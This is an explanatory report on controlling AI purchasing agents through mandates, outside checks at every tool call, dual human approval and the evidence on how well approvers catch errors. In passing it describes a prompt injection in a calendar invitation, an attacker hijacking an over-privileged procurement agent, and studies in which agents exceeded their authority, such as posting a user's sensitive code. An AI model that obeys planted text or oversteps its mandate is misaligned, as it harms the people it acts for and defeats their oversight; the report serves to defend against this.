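For example, a company might require a 90% probability that all four conditions hold before the agent accepts a short delay, and 99.5% before it accepts a new address. Suppose an email seems to come from the seal supplier, and the system estimates that probability at 97%. The agent could accept a three-day delay based on that email, but it would have to ask about a new address. These percentages are invented, and the paper proposes none.

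A reliable value for P is hard to find. If a language model estimates P, a forged email that fools the model also raises the estimate. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such measures can be inaccurate or open to manipulation. Mandato does not use probabilities, so it treats a doubtful email the same as a reliable one.

Surapani and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Fixed rules decide what the agent may not do, and a risk score can add a confirmation or extra logging to a change the rules permit. The score would reflect whether untrusted content influenced the action and whether the agent is behaving unusually. This seems the safest use of a score for purchase orders, because the fixed limits still apply if the score is too low, and a score that is too high only leads to an unnecessary question.

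### Why the check sits outside the model

Limits in a prompt are not enough, because a prompt only influences the model. Surapani and colleagues add that nobody can verify how a model will respond to every text an attacker might send, and that a prompt leaves no record of anyone permitting or refusing a call. They still see value in training models to respect instructions, because it leaves fewer bad calls for the outside check to catch.

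They illustrate this with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an external address. The agent obeys and tries to look up the salary. The outside check refuses the call because the task covers only the calendar, so it does not have to recognise the line as an attack. Likewise, if a supplier's email tricks the purchasing agent into requesting €46 a seal, the change still has to wait under the mandate, however convincing the email was.

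In Mandato, the check runs in a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the company's systems. Those systems accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent cannot connect to them directly. The company also has to close every other route, because an agent with an employee's password for the ERP system's ordinary screens could change the order there without going through the proxy.

The location of a check affects what information it can use. Surapani and colleagues compare six locations and recommend using several checks together. A check close to the model can use the email that prompted a call, but the agent may be able to bypass it. A check in the ERP system is much harder to bypass, but it may have only a valid account's request to change the quantity to 2,100.

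The check must also run at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners show why with a hypothetical organisation that uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and communicate with vendors. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at installation. Other agents come to rely on the first agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the first agent uses and gains all that agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

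A check at every call would have compared each contract change and payment with the agent's mandate. The attacker could still have done whatever the mandate allowed. In the seal example, that would have meant moving the delivery by five days and ordering another 100 seals, which would have cost the company €4,000. The attacker could not have raised the price or redirected the goods without somebody's confirmation.

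Permissions can also change while the agent works. A quota may run out, the goods may arrive, or the manager may withdraw the mandate. A check at the start of the task would miss these changes.

Surapani and colleagues estimate that fully evaluating a call could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which adds up when an agent makes hundreds of calls. Racioppi aims for a much shorter delay, no more than 5% of a tool's usual running time in 95% of the calls that run at once. Even the longer delay hardly matters for order changes, since suppliers can take days to reply to an email.

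### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested what agents do when no outside check stops them. They collected 44 real cases of agents going beyond their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks, each with an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one task, a user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult an online forum. During one run of this task, the agent found the right solution but also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

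The researchers ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that lets a model work as an agent), for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment did not block the unauthorised actions, but the agent could always complete the task without them. The agent could also ask questions of a simulated user, who refused any unauthorised action it proposed.

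The agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. It was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Completing the task did not show that an agent had kept to its instructions, since 19.1% of the completed runs included an unauthorised action.

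In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the environment contained malicious instructions (17.6%). A purchasing agent routinely faces ordinary pressures, such as a supplier who wants an answer by noon, and a filter that catches only malicious emails would not address them.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. However, the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often in tasks where the boundary was easier to see, so the difference does not prove that asking prevents violations.

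The 19.2% rate describes the study's test tasks, not everyday purchasing. Zhang and colleagues started from known failures and built some form of pressure into every task, which probably raises the rate, but they counted only the actions on each task's list, so they may have missed other violations. A language model judged the runs, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 sampled runs about whether the agent had exceeded its authority. The study gives companies a good reason not to rely on the agent's model alone, but it did not test whether an outside check would have prevented the violations.

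### Whether agents should make sensitive changes at all

The six cyber agencies recommend stricter limits than those in the mandate for the seals. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices and testing methods mature, they want organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest looking for safer alternatives to an agent. For instance, if a supplier confirms its orders electronically in a standard format, the buyer can read the confirmations with ordinary software.

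Under this advice, the agent could keep the grant for short delays and perhaps the one for small increases. It is less clear whether it could still propose a new price. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend human approval for an agent's high-stakes actions, as well as agreement among several agents. That recommendation would have little point if agents never took part in high-stakes work. Perhaps the agencies mean it as a safeguard for organisations that go further than they advise.

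Surapani and colleagues, by contrast, would let agents make payments and delete data if the person responsible approves each such action again. Armesto and Kolb count it as a failure when an agent refers a trivial, reversible action that the policy allows to a person, and they write that "Escalating every episode is safe but unusable." Neither paper responds to the agencies directly.

Keeping agents away from sensitive changes entirely also has a practical drawback. When the supplier asks for €46, somebody still has to read the email, find the order and decide. If an agent prepares the change and a person has to confirm it, that person still makes the decision. The company saves the preparation work without losing control, as long as the person examines the request as carefully as she would have without the agent.

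The agencies' position is convincing for changes that take effect immediately. Zhang and colleagues' results show that agents can overstep under ordinary pressure, and Racioppi has not yet published any test of Mandato. A company therefore has good reason to let an agent make only small, reversible changes on its own. The position is weaker for changes that wait for confirmation, because their risk depends largely on how well the approver checks them.

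### Permitted changes that are still wrong

A change can satisfy every rule in the mandate and still be a bad decision. Racioppi acknowledges that Mandato "bounds authority, not competence".

The software permits a change as long as the date is within the range, even if the agent has confused two orders or agreed too readily to a date that leaves the plant short of seals.

The manager could reduce the risk by allowing only one day's delay, but then she would have to handle many harmless requests herself. She could also give the agent access to the plant's stock figures, which might help it make better decisions, but the check would still compare only the date with the permitted range.

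## Dual authority and the second approver

Under the mandate for the pump seals, a price of €46 needs confirmation, but the mandate doesn't specify who must confirm it or whether one confirmation is enough. If the manager who runs the agent can release the change alone, a careless or dishonest manager can still add €12,000 to the order. Dual authority prevents this by requiring a second, independent authorised party to approve the change. The rule is decades older than AI agents, and it is not obvious whether software can be one of the two parties.

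### Where the rule comes from

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder proposed a principle they called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The passage, which Shostack reproduces in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, credits R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea applies to computers.

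In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied similar thinking to business transactions, and one of their examples was purchasing. Different people should authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Somebody who could do all four could order from a firm that doesn't exist and pay it for goods that never arrive. Their paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

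Purchasing departments call this division segregation of duties. Dual authority instead puts two people on the same step, and a company may need both. Under segregation of duties, the manager orders the seals, the warehouse records their arrival and the accounts department pays. But if the manager raises the price on the order to €46, the supplier's invoice will match the order, and neither the warehouse nor the accounts department will have a reason to object. A second approver checks the price before it reaches the order.

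In finance, dual authority is often called "four eyes", because two people look at a transaction before it goes through. The two don't need fixed roles. Two bank clerks can each enter some payments and approve others, as long as neither approves their own entries. Security specialists call this dynamic separation of duty, because the system has to track who took the earlier step in the same transaction. Nash and Poland describe a widely used product for financial transactions that enforced separation of duty but met neither the US government's security criteria of the time nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

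NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that US federal agencies use, includes a control called "Dual authorization" (AC-3(2)). It requires two authorised individuals to approve an action before the system executes it. Each organisation decides which actions the control covers. NIST presents it as a way to reduce the risk from insiders.

Two insiders who work together can still defeat dual authority. NIST therefore advises organisations to consider rotating the approval duty, so that a dishonest manager can't count on the same friendly colleague every time. The Missouri Office of Administration's guideline *Separation of Duties* is based on the premise that collusion is much less likely than misconduct by one person.

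NIST also makes allowance for emergencies. Under an older wording, still shown on the security company Tenable's page *AC 3(2)*, organisations do not require dual authorization when public and environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Under release 5.1 of the catalogue, they only have to consider the risk of using dual authorization in such situations. Neither version mentions commercial losses, so a company could hardly rely on this allowance when a production line is about to stop.

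### What a second approver protects against

If the supplier writes that the price will rise to €40.60 and the agent reads €46, a manager in a hurry may miss the mistake, but the second approver may still catch it. Fraud also becomes harder, since a supplier who has bribed the manager must bribe or deceive somebody else too. A thief who has stolen the manager's password can't complete the change without also getting into the second approver's account.

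To catch an error, the second approver has to look at the evidence rather than trust the manager's approval. To resist fraud, the second approver should not report to the manager, who could pressure a subordinate to agree. Requiring a second approver reduces the threat from a stolen password only if the two accounts are independent, which they aren't if one IT administrator can reset both passwords.

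A simple formula gives the chance that a wrong change gets past both people:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

The last term is the chance that the second approver misses a wrong change that the manager has missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the manager misses 10 out of 100 wrong changes. If the second approver also misses one in ten, and the two miss changes independently, only one wrong change gets through. But if six of the manager's ten misses involve forged letters that would also fool the second approver, at least six get through. A company that adds a second approver without giving that person another source of information may gain much less than it expects.

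### From proposal to changed order

For the price of €46, the manager could be the first approver and a financial controller the second. The sequence would then be:

1. The agent proposes the change. It submits the new price and the reason, and attaches the supplier's email.
2. The system freezes the proposal by storing a copy that nobody can edit. The order itself stays at €40.
3. The manager and the controller see the same copy, with the reason and the original email. The system, not the agent, works out that the total would go from €80,000 to €92,000.
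4. Each of them approves or refuses from a personal account.
5. The system verifies that the accounts belong to two different people and that both are entitled to approve a change of this kind and size.
6. The system alters the order once, exactly as the proposal states.

Any later edit voids both approvals. If the supplier then offers €45, the agent has to submit a new proposal, even though the price is lower. This is stricter than the SAP workflow, where a company can choose not to restart approval when a particular field changes. The strict rule causes some tedious repetition, but a system that let small corrections through would need to define "small", and somebody could still get a harmless change approved and then make it harmful through a series of small edits.

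The order can also change while a frozen proposal is waiting. The agent may use its grant for small increases to raise the quantity to 2,100 seals. At €46 each, those cost €96,600, but the approvers agreed to €92,000. Before the last step, the system therefore has to compare the order with the version the approvers saw and return the proposal to them if the two differ.

The fifth step is harder than it looks because systems identify accounts, not people. Saltzer and Schroeder call an identity that several people may share a "protection group". If the purchasing department has a shared login, the manager could approve the same change twice, once from her own account and once from the department's. NIST tells organisations to weigh the lack of accountability before they permit shared accounts. For dual authority, it is simpler to bar them from approving anything.

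### Tying an approval to one exact change

If the ERP system records only "approved by the manager" beside an order, the company may be unable to show later which price she approved. Ganesan's design uses a digital signature to tie each approval to one exact action. The approver signs with a passkey, a cryptographic key that she keeps on a device such as her phone and unlocks with, for example, a fingerprint.

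The language model never has access to any key. When the agent requests an action that needs approval, a separate program called the authenticator creates a record containing the service, the action, a reference to the agent's mandate, a one-time code from the service and a counter that only goes up. The authenticator then sends the approver a summary. If she agrees, her passkey signs a hash of the record, which is a short code computed from its contents. Any change to the contents produces a different hash.

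Suppose the manager signs for €46 and a hijacked agent then submits €49 with her signature. The new record has a different hash, so the signature does not match and the service refuses the request. The service also refuses a second submission of the approved request, because the one-time code is no longer valid and the counter has not risen. Under this design, a counter that fails to rise suggests that somebody has copied the agent's key, so the service revokes the agent's credential.

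The design uses only one approver, who may also be the person who signed the agent's mandate. Its threat model excludes an approver who knowingly approves something harmful, which is one of the main reasons to have a second approver. For dual authority, the ERP system would have to require two signatures on the same hash from passkeys belonging to different people, since one person can own several passkeys. The record would also need to include the state of the order when the approvers saw it, or a change in quantity could go undetected.

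A signature shows what an approver signed, but not whether they understood it. The approver sees only the summary, so the summary has to match the record. Ganesan plans to prove formally that nobody can reuse an approval, but has not yet done so.

### Whether the agent can be one of the two

A company might claim that it already has dual authority when an agent proposes €46 and the manager approves. The agent has read the email and compared it with the order, the manager has agreed, and the log shows two identities. The argument against counting the agent goes as follows:

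1. Dual authority protects the company only if two judgments have to fail before a bad change takes effect.
2. The two judgments must be independent, so that whatever misleads or corrupts one does not automatically do the same to the other.
3. A different person must be accountable for each judgment.
4. An agent that the requester runs is not independent of the requester, who chooses its instructions and controls what it reads.
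5. Only the requester answers for that agent's judgment, so counting the agent means counting the requester twice.
6. The agent therefore cannot be one of the two.

The first two premises follow from the arithmetic above. The third is easier to dispute, since a careful check is useful whoever answers for it, but accountability gives people a reason to be careful. A controller who may lose a job over a bad approval has some motive to read the contract and to refuse an insistent colleague. An agent has no job to lose. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and so as the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. A company can give an agent an account and log what it does, which makes its actions traceable. But if the agent agreed to a bad price, the company would still need to find a person to answer for it.

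Saltzer and Schroeder's principle lets "distinct programs" hold the two keys, which seems to count against the argument. A program is a good keyholder for some purposes. For example, one that releases orders only to addresses on the company's list of sites would stop a thief with a stolen password from redirecting the goods. But such a program applies a decision somebody made in advance. The manager's mandate contains no such decision about €46, so the price goes to a person. NIST's wording is narrower and requires "two authorized individuals". Elsewhere the same catalogue distinguishes users from "processes acting on behalf of users", and an agent is one of those processes.

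The fourth and fifth premises apply only to an agent that the requester runs. Suppose the finance department runs its own checking agent on a different model, with access to contracts that the purchasing agent cannot read. The controller answers for this agent, and the manager can't change its instructions. It is a better check than the manager's own agent, but both agents read the same supplier's email and may accept the same forgery. The controller has also taken responsibility only for setting up the checker and has not looked at this particular price.

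An agent's check is still useful. In seconds, an agent can compare €46 with the contract price and with what the company paid last year, and notice that the email came from an unfamiliar address. The check is informative whenever the agent is more likely to object to a wrong change than to a correct one, so an approver can learn a lot from it even if it is often mistaken. As an invented example, suppose 5 out of 100 price changes are wrong, and the agent objects to 4 of those and to 10 of the 95 correct ones. An objection then raises the chance that a change is wrong from 5% to 29%, and the lack of an objection lowers it to about 1%.

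A company can use this information by letting the agent's objection hold up a change until a person has looked into it, without counting the agent's agreement as one of the two approvals. A mistaken objection then causes only a delay, whereas counting a mistaken agreement could cost €12,000. But people may check less carefully once they know the agent has found no problem.

### One person, two people or two agents

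The table compares three ways to handle the price of €46.

| Arrangement | People who judge the price | What it can catch | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent and the manager who runs it | One | The agent's misreading of an email | A careless or bribed manager; a thief with her password |
| The agent, the manager and the controller | Two | The same, and also the manager's own error or fraud | Collusion; a forged document that fools both people |
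| The agent and a second, checking agent | None | Wrong sums; a price that differs from the contract | A forged email that misleads both agents; nobody has decided whether the price is acceptable |

Only the arrangement with two people counts as dual authority for this change. One person's approval may be enough for a smaller change, such as 80 extra seals, where requiring two signatures would be wasteful.

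If a planner at the plant asks for 2,150 seals and the manager approves the change the agent prepares, two employees have judged the quantity. The company could count the planner as the first party if the planner has authority to request the increase. The price of €46 is different because the request comes from the supplier, who profits from the change and has no authority over the buyer's orders.

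Using two agents is the cheapest arrangement, and they could check every order. For high-stakes actions, however, the six cyber agencies that advise caution with agentic AI recommend a person's approval as well as agreement among several agents. Splitting the work between agents achieves little if one person runs them all. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about a single agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments. Whoever controls such an agent can invent a supplier and pay it, which is the fraud that Clark and Wilson described.

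### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes a two-person rule for one narrow use, remote biometric identification. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on an identification from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database, according to the European Commission's *Recital 17*. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

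The two-person rule does not apply yet. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 14 is in section 2, so the two-person rule applies from 2 December 2027.

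The two-confirmation rule in paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, and the areas that White & Case lists for Annex III do not include purchasing. A company could still borrow the wording for its own rules. The Act requires both confirmations to come from "natural persons", so the system's own identification does not count as one of them. Under an equivalent rule for purchase orders, two people would have to confirm an agent's change.

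### When two approvals are really one

A buyer who runs an agent may try to approve that agent's changes. If the agent has its own account, a system that only compares accounts will treat the buyer and the agent as separate parties and let the change through. The same system would have blocked the buyer's approval if the agent had used the buyer's account. Separate accounts are still worth having, because they distinguish the agent's work from the buyer's. The company can solve the problem by recording who runs each agent and treating the two as one party. The buyer's approval can then count as the first of the two required, but someone else must give the second. In Ganesan's design, the record of each action already names the person under whose mandate the agent acted.

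The agent's rights also need a limit. NIST has a control that prevents chosen software from running with more privileges than the person using it. Without such a limit, a junior buyer who is not allowed to approve price changes could get one through by asking an agent that is allowed to approve them.

Two people can also give only one judgment between them if both rely on the same AI summary. Suppose the agent reports that a contract clause lets the supplier pass on higher steel costs, when the contract has no such clause, and the manager and controller both approve €46. Every check in the approval sequence has succeeded, but both people have judged only the summary. Attaching the contract helps only if an approver reads it. The company could give the approvers different tasks, with the manager judging the price and the controller reading the clause or phoning the supplier on a number already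 in its record. A second summary from another model might catch an invented clause, but it would help little if the contract itself were forged.

Deputies can cause the same problem without any AI. Suppose the controller goes on leave and names the manager as deputy. The manager requests the price change, approves it as manager, and approves it again on the controller's behalf. A system that checks only roles will accept this, because both roles have approved, even though one person filled both. The system should check which people are approving, including deputies, and send the request to someone else if the same person appears twice. NIST notes that violations of separation of duties can span several systems, so the check may need the leave calendar as well as the ERP system. If the controller's deputy is an AI agent, the change still has only one human approver.

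### When the second approver is away

Suppose the supplier writes on a Friday evening that it will ship the seals only at €46. The plant will run out on Monday, a stoppage would cost €30,000 a day, and the controller is on a long flight. Waiting for the second approval could cost more than the €12,000 it protects.

The company can avoid most such cases by naming in advance a deputy who does not request changes. The manager may also be able to reduce the amount that needs immediate approval. If 200 seals would keep the plant running until the controller lands, the other 1,800 can wait. The 200 cost only €1,200 extra at the new price, and a company might reasonably let one person approve an increase of that size.

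If neither option is available, the company needs an emergency exception. NIST's control AC-3(10) allows an "audited override" of the usual access rules. The organisation defines beforehand which roles may use it and when, and the system records each use. NIST's examples include a threat to human life and an event that threatens critical business functions, so a stopped production line could qualify. The manager alone would approve the price and give a reason, and the controller would review the decision on returning. Similarly, the Missouri Office of Administration requires agencies that cannot separate roles to use compensating controls such as more auditing.

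A later review may come too late to prevent the loss, because the supplier may already have shipped the seals at €46. A fraudster could also exploit the exception, since he can send an urgent email on a Friday evening as easily as a real supplier can. The company should therefore use the plant's own stock figures to confirm an emergency. It should cap the amount one person can approve, and exclude changes to delivery addresses and bank details from the exception, because it could lose all the goods or the whole payment. The agent can prepare the change and try to reach the controller, but it should not be allowed to use the override itself, since agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests often exceeded their authority under ordinary pressures.

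## How well approvers catch wrong changes

Suppose agents propose 1,000 order changes and 20 of them are wrong. One reviewer who misses 30% of wrong changes lets six through on average. A second reviewer with the same miss rate reduces this to 1.8 (20 × 0.3 × 0.3) if the two make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer instead misses 80% of the wrong changes that the first missed, 4.8 still get through (20 × 0.3 × 0.8), even though the second review takes the same amount of work.

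Adding a second reviewer can let more wrong changes through. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone would miss 30% of 20 wrong changes, or six. If that reviewer relaxes because somebody else will also look, and misses 40%, eight wrong changes reach the second reviewer. If the second reviewer misses 80% of those, an average of 6.4 get through.

These figures are invented. Studies of hospitals and of people who supervise AI agents give some idea of the real ones.

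### Why two people miss the same mistake

The controller relies on the same forged email as the manager and may also defer to her. Because the manager knows the supplier and her approval is already on the screen, the controller looks for reasons to agree. Each may also believe that the other has done the real checking. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task.

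Some mistakes are also hard to see. Two people who have never met can both miss a one-digit difference between part numbers, so even complete independence would not bring the result down to 1.8 if most wrong changes were of this kind.

### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the patient gets it. The check is independent if the second nurse works from the original order without knowing the first nurse's answer, and primed if the second nurse already knows it.

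Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a study in which she and her colleagues watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 children. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses. The checks were actually independent for only 1%, and in 93% of checks the nurses shared information as they went. Required checks were not associated with fewer or less serious errors. When the rules left the choice to the nurses, doses that got a second check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others. Perhaps nurses ask for a second check when something seems odd, and then look properly. But the study was observational, so the two groups of doses may have differed in other ways.

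*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's wards, describes why the nurses primed each other. They needed two signatures but lacked the people and time for two separate checks. Some also thought the second check was pointless for a familiar medicine, with one nurse saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

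Experimental evidence is more favourable to double checking. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) put nurses in a simulated scenario that contained deliberate errors. Most pairs in both groups missed the errors, but seven of the 21 pairs that double-checked found them, compared with two of the 22 pairs in the single-check group.

A more recent simulation by Westbrook and her colleagues required paired nurses to check independently. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared sets of medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs found 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, pairs should have found nearly 89%. They achieved only about half of that improvement, despite working independently.

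Only experienced nurses benefited from working in pairs, with their detection rate rising from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 73.0% of errors alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Westbrook blames social loafing and reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. That figure apparently describes individual performance, because the pairs together found more errors than nurses working alone.

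Westbrook leads a coalition that wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks, so her article is partly advocacy. However, the wider evidence is also weak. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double checking reduces errors or harm compared with single checking. Only three of its studies explained whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones. An older trial, summarised in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The trial's researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered in practice.

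### How far the hospital results apply to purchasing

A controller who sees a proposed price of €46 with the manager's approval beside it is doing a primed check. This situation is therefore closer to the hospital wards where required double checks brought no benefit than to the simulation that enforced independent checks.

Purchasing errors are probably harder to catch than dosing errors, because a nurse can compare a dose with a written order, while a controller often has no correct price to compare with €46 and has to judge whether the supplier's reasons are good enough. But a purchasing approver can usually spend an hour on a doubtful change, which a nurse with a patient in pain cannot do.

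Hospitals also use double checks mainly against mistakes, while companies use them against fraud as well. A bribed manager may not attempt a fraudulent change for fear that the controller will notice. The error counts in these studies do not measure this deterrent effect, so they may understate the value of a second approver. The effect is weak, however, if everyone in the department knows that the controller approves every request.

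Double checking is not necessarily better in office work than on hospital wards. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) reports a trial in which 100 postgraduate students copied results from published medical trials. A double check followed, but it was not enough to minimise errors. An agent does similar work when it copies figures from a supplier's confirmation.

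### How people approve agents' requests

Users accept 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 20 of 1,000 changes are wrong, a reviewer who catches 14 of them and refuses nothing else approves 98.6% of all the changes, while someone who never looks approves 100%. Most of the requests to Claude Code's users are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. Comparing the acceptance rate with how users respond to whole plans is more informative. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when the question seems worth their attention.

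Anthropic also ran a study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew it was a coding study but weren't told which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. During each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

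The same commands went to "auto mode", in which a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. People caught only six of the 116 that it let through. If their misses had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16. Either the model or a person stopped 89.6% of the commands, only slightly more than the model's 89.0%.

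Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and a controller responsible for the company's money may be more careful. But the lack of personal stakes doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, since the testers had no more at stake at the start.

Many users stop reading requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information, for example by naming a script without explaining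 what the script would do. These reports don't show how often approval works well, because people rarely report a request they handled correctly.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. The final sample had 113 participants. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, a language model let some actions through and asked about the rest. The third group first set its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

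| Group | Requests per person | Unassigned actions approved when asked | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Model screened actions first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| Set its own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

The people who approved every action let through 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unassigned ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Those who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was working, and then they usually said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 unassigned actions that went ahead in their group.

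Some of these actions look useful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so approving them is not always as bad as approving a false price. Yan also added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, and this group saw only the requests its rules produced. The result still matters for mandates, because managers may be tempted to choose "waits for confirmation" for anything they are unsure about.

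### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output and discount information that contradicts it, affects even experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one. They also corrected 29 wrong judgments with the AI's help. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

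The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. A purchasing screen creates the same difference in effort if approvers can accept any change with one click but must write a reason for each refusal.

An attacker can exploit tired approvers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions research anticipating attacks that wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, a dishonest supplier could propose 40 trivial date changes before asking for a new delivery address.

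### What an AI approver catches

Because people review long series of requests so poorly, a company may want another agent to approve them. The previous section explains why an agent's agreement should not count as the second approval, but the agent can still be a useful check if it catches enough wrong changes.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius that ran a small shop in the company's office and often gave away discounts and free goods. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Cash's involvement.

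The approval rate alone doesn't show that Cash approved refunds wrongly, since some of those customers may have deserved one. A proposed onion contract is clearer evidence of a missed error. An employee suggested agreeing to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign when another employee pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. Making Claudius follow procedures helped more than Cash's oversight. Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which usually led to higher prices and longer waits but made the quotes more realistic.

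These agents ran on 2025 models, and Cash had to promote sales targets as well as control spending. The model behind auto mode has the narrower job of judging actions. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A purchasing checker could make the same mistake with an email that says "as discussed with your manager".

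By design, the approving model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and text planted in a document can't reach it directly. Performance on the 52 cases got worse when Anthropic included the withheld materials.

A checker reviewing the €46 price would need more information, because it has to know what the contract allows. The company could give it the contract price and past prices from the ERP system but withhold the agent's argument for accepting the increase.

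### Remedies for careless approval

It is unclear whether approvers catch more wrong changes when they are asked less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less careful with every request, and finds that sending them everything can be less safe than sending them a selection. That result comes from a model, not an experiment with people. In Yan's study, the two groups that received fewer requests approved a larger share of the unassigned actions. But 18 actions may be too few to tire anyone, so the study hardly tests whether fewer requests help over a working day.

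Which requests approvers see probably matters more than how many. Users' willingness to reject whole plans suggests asking approvers about a complete change, with its price, quantity and date together, instead of about each tool call. If a manager never wants the agent to do something, her mandate should prohibit it. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked 31 unassigned actions without anyone having to reject them at the time.

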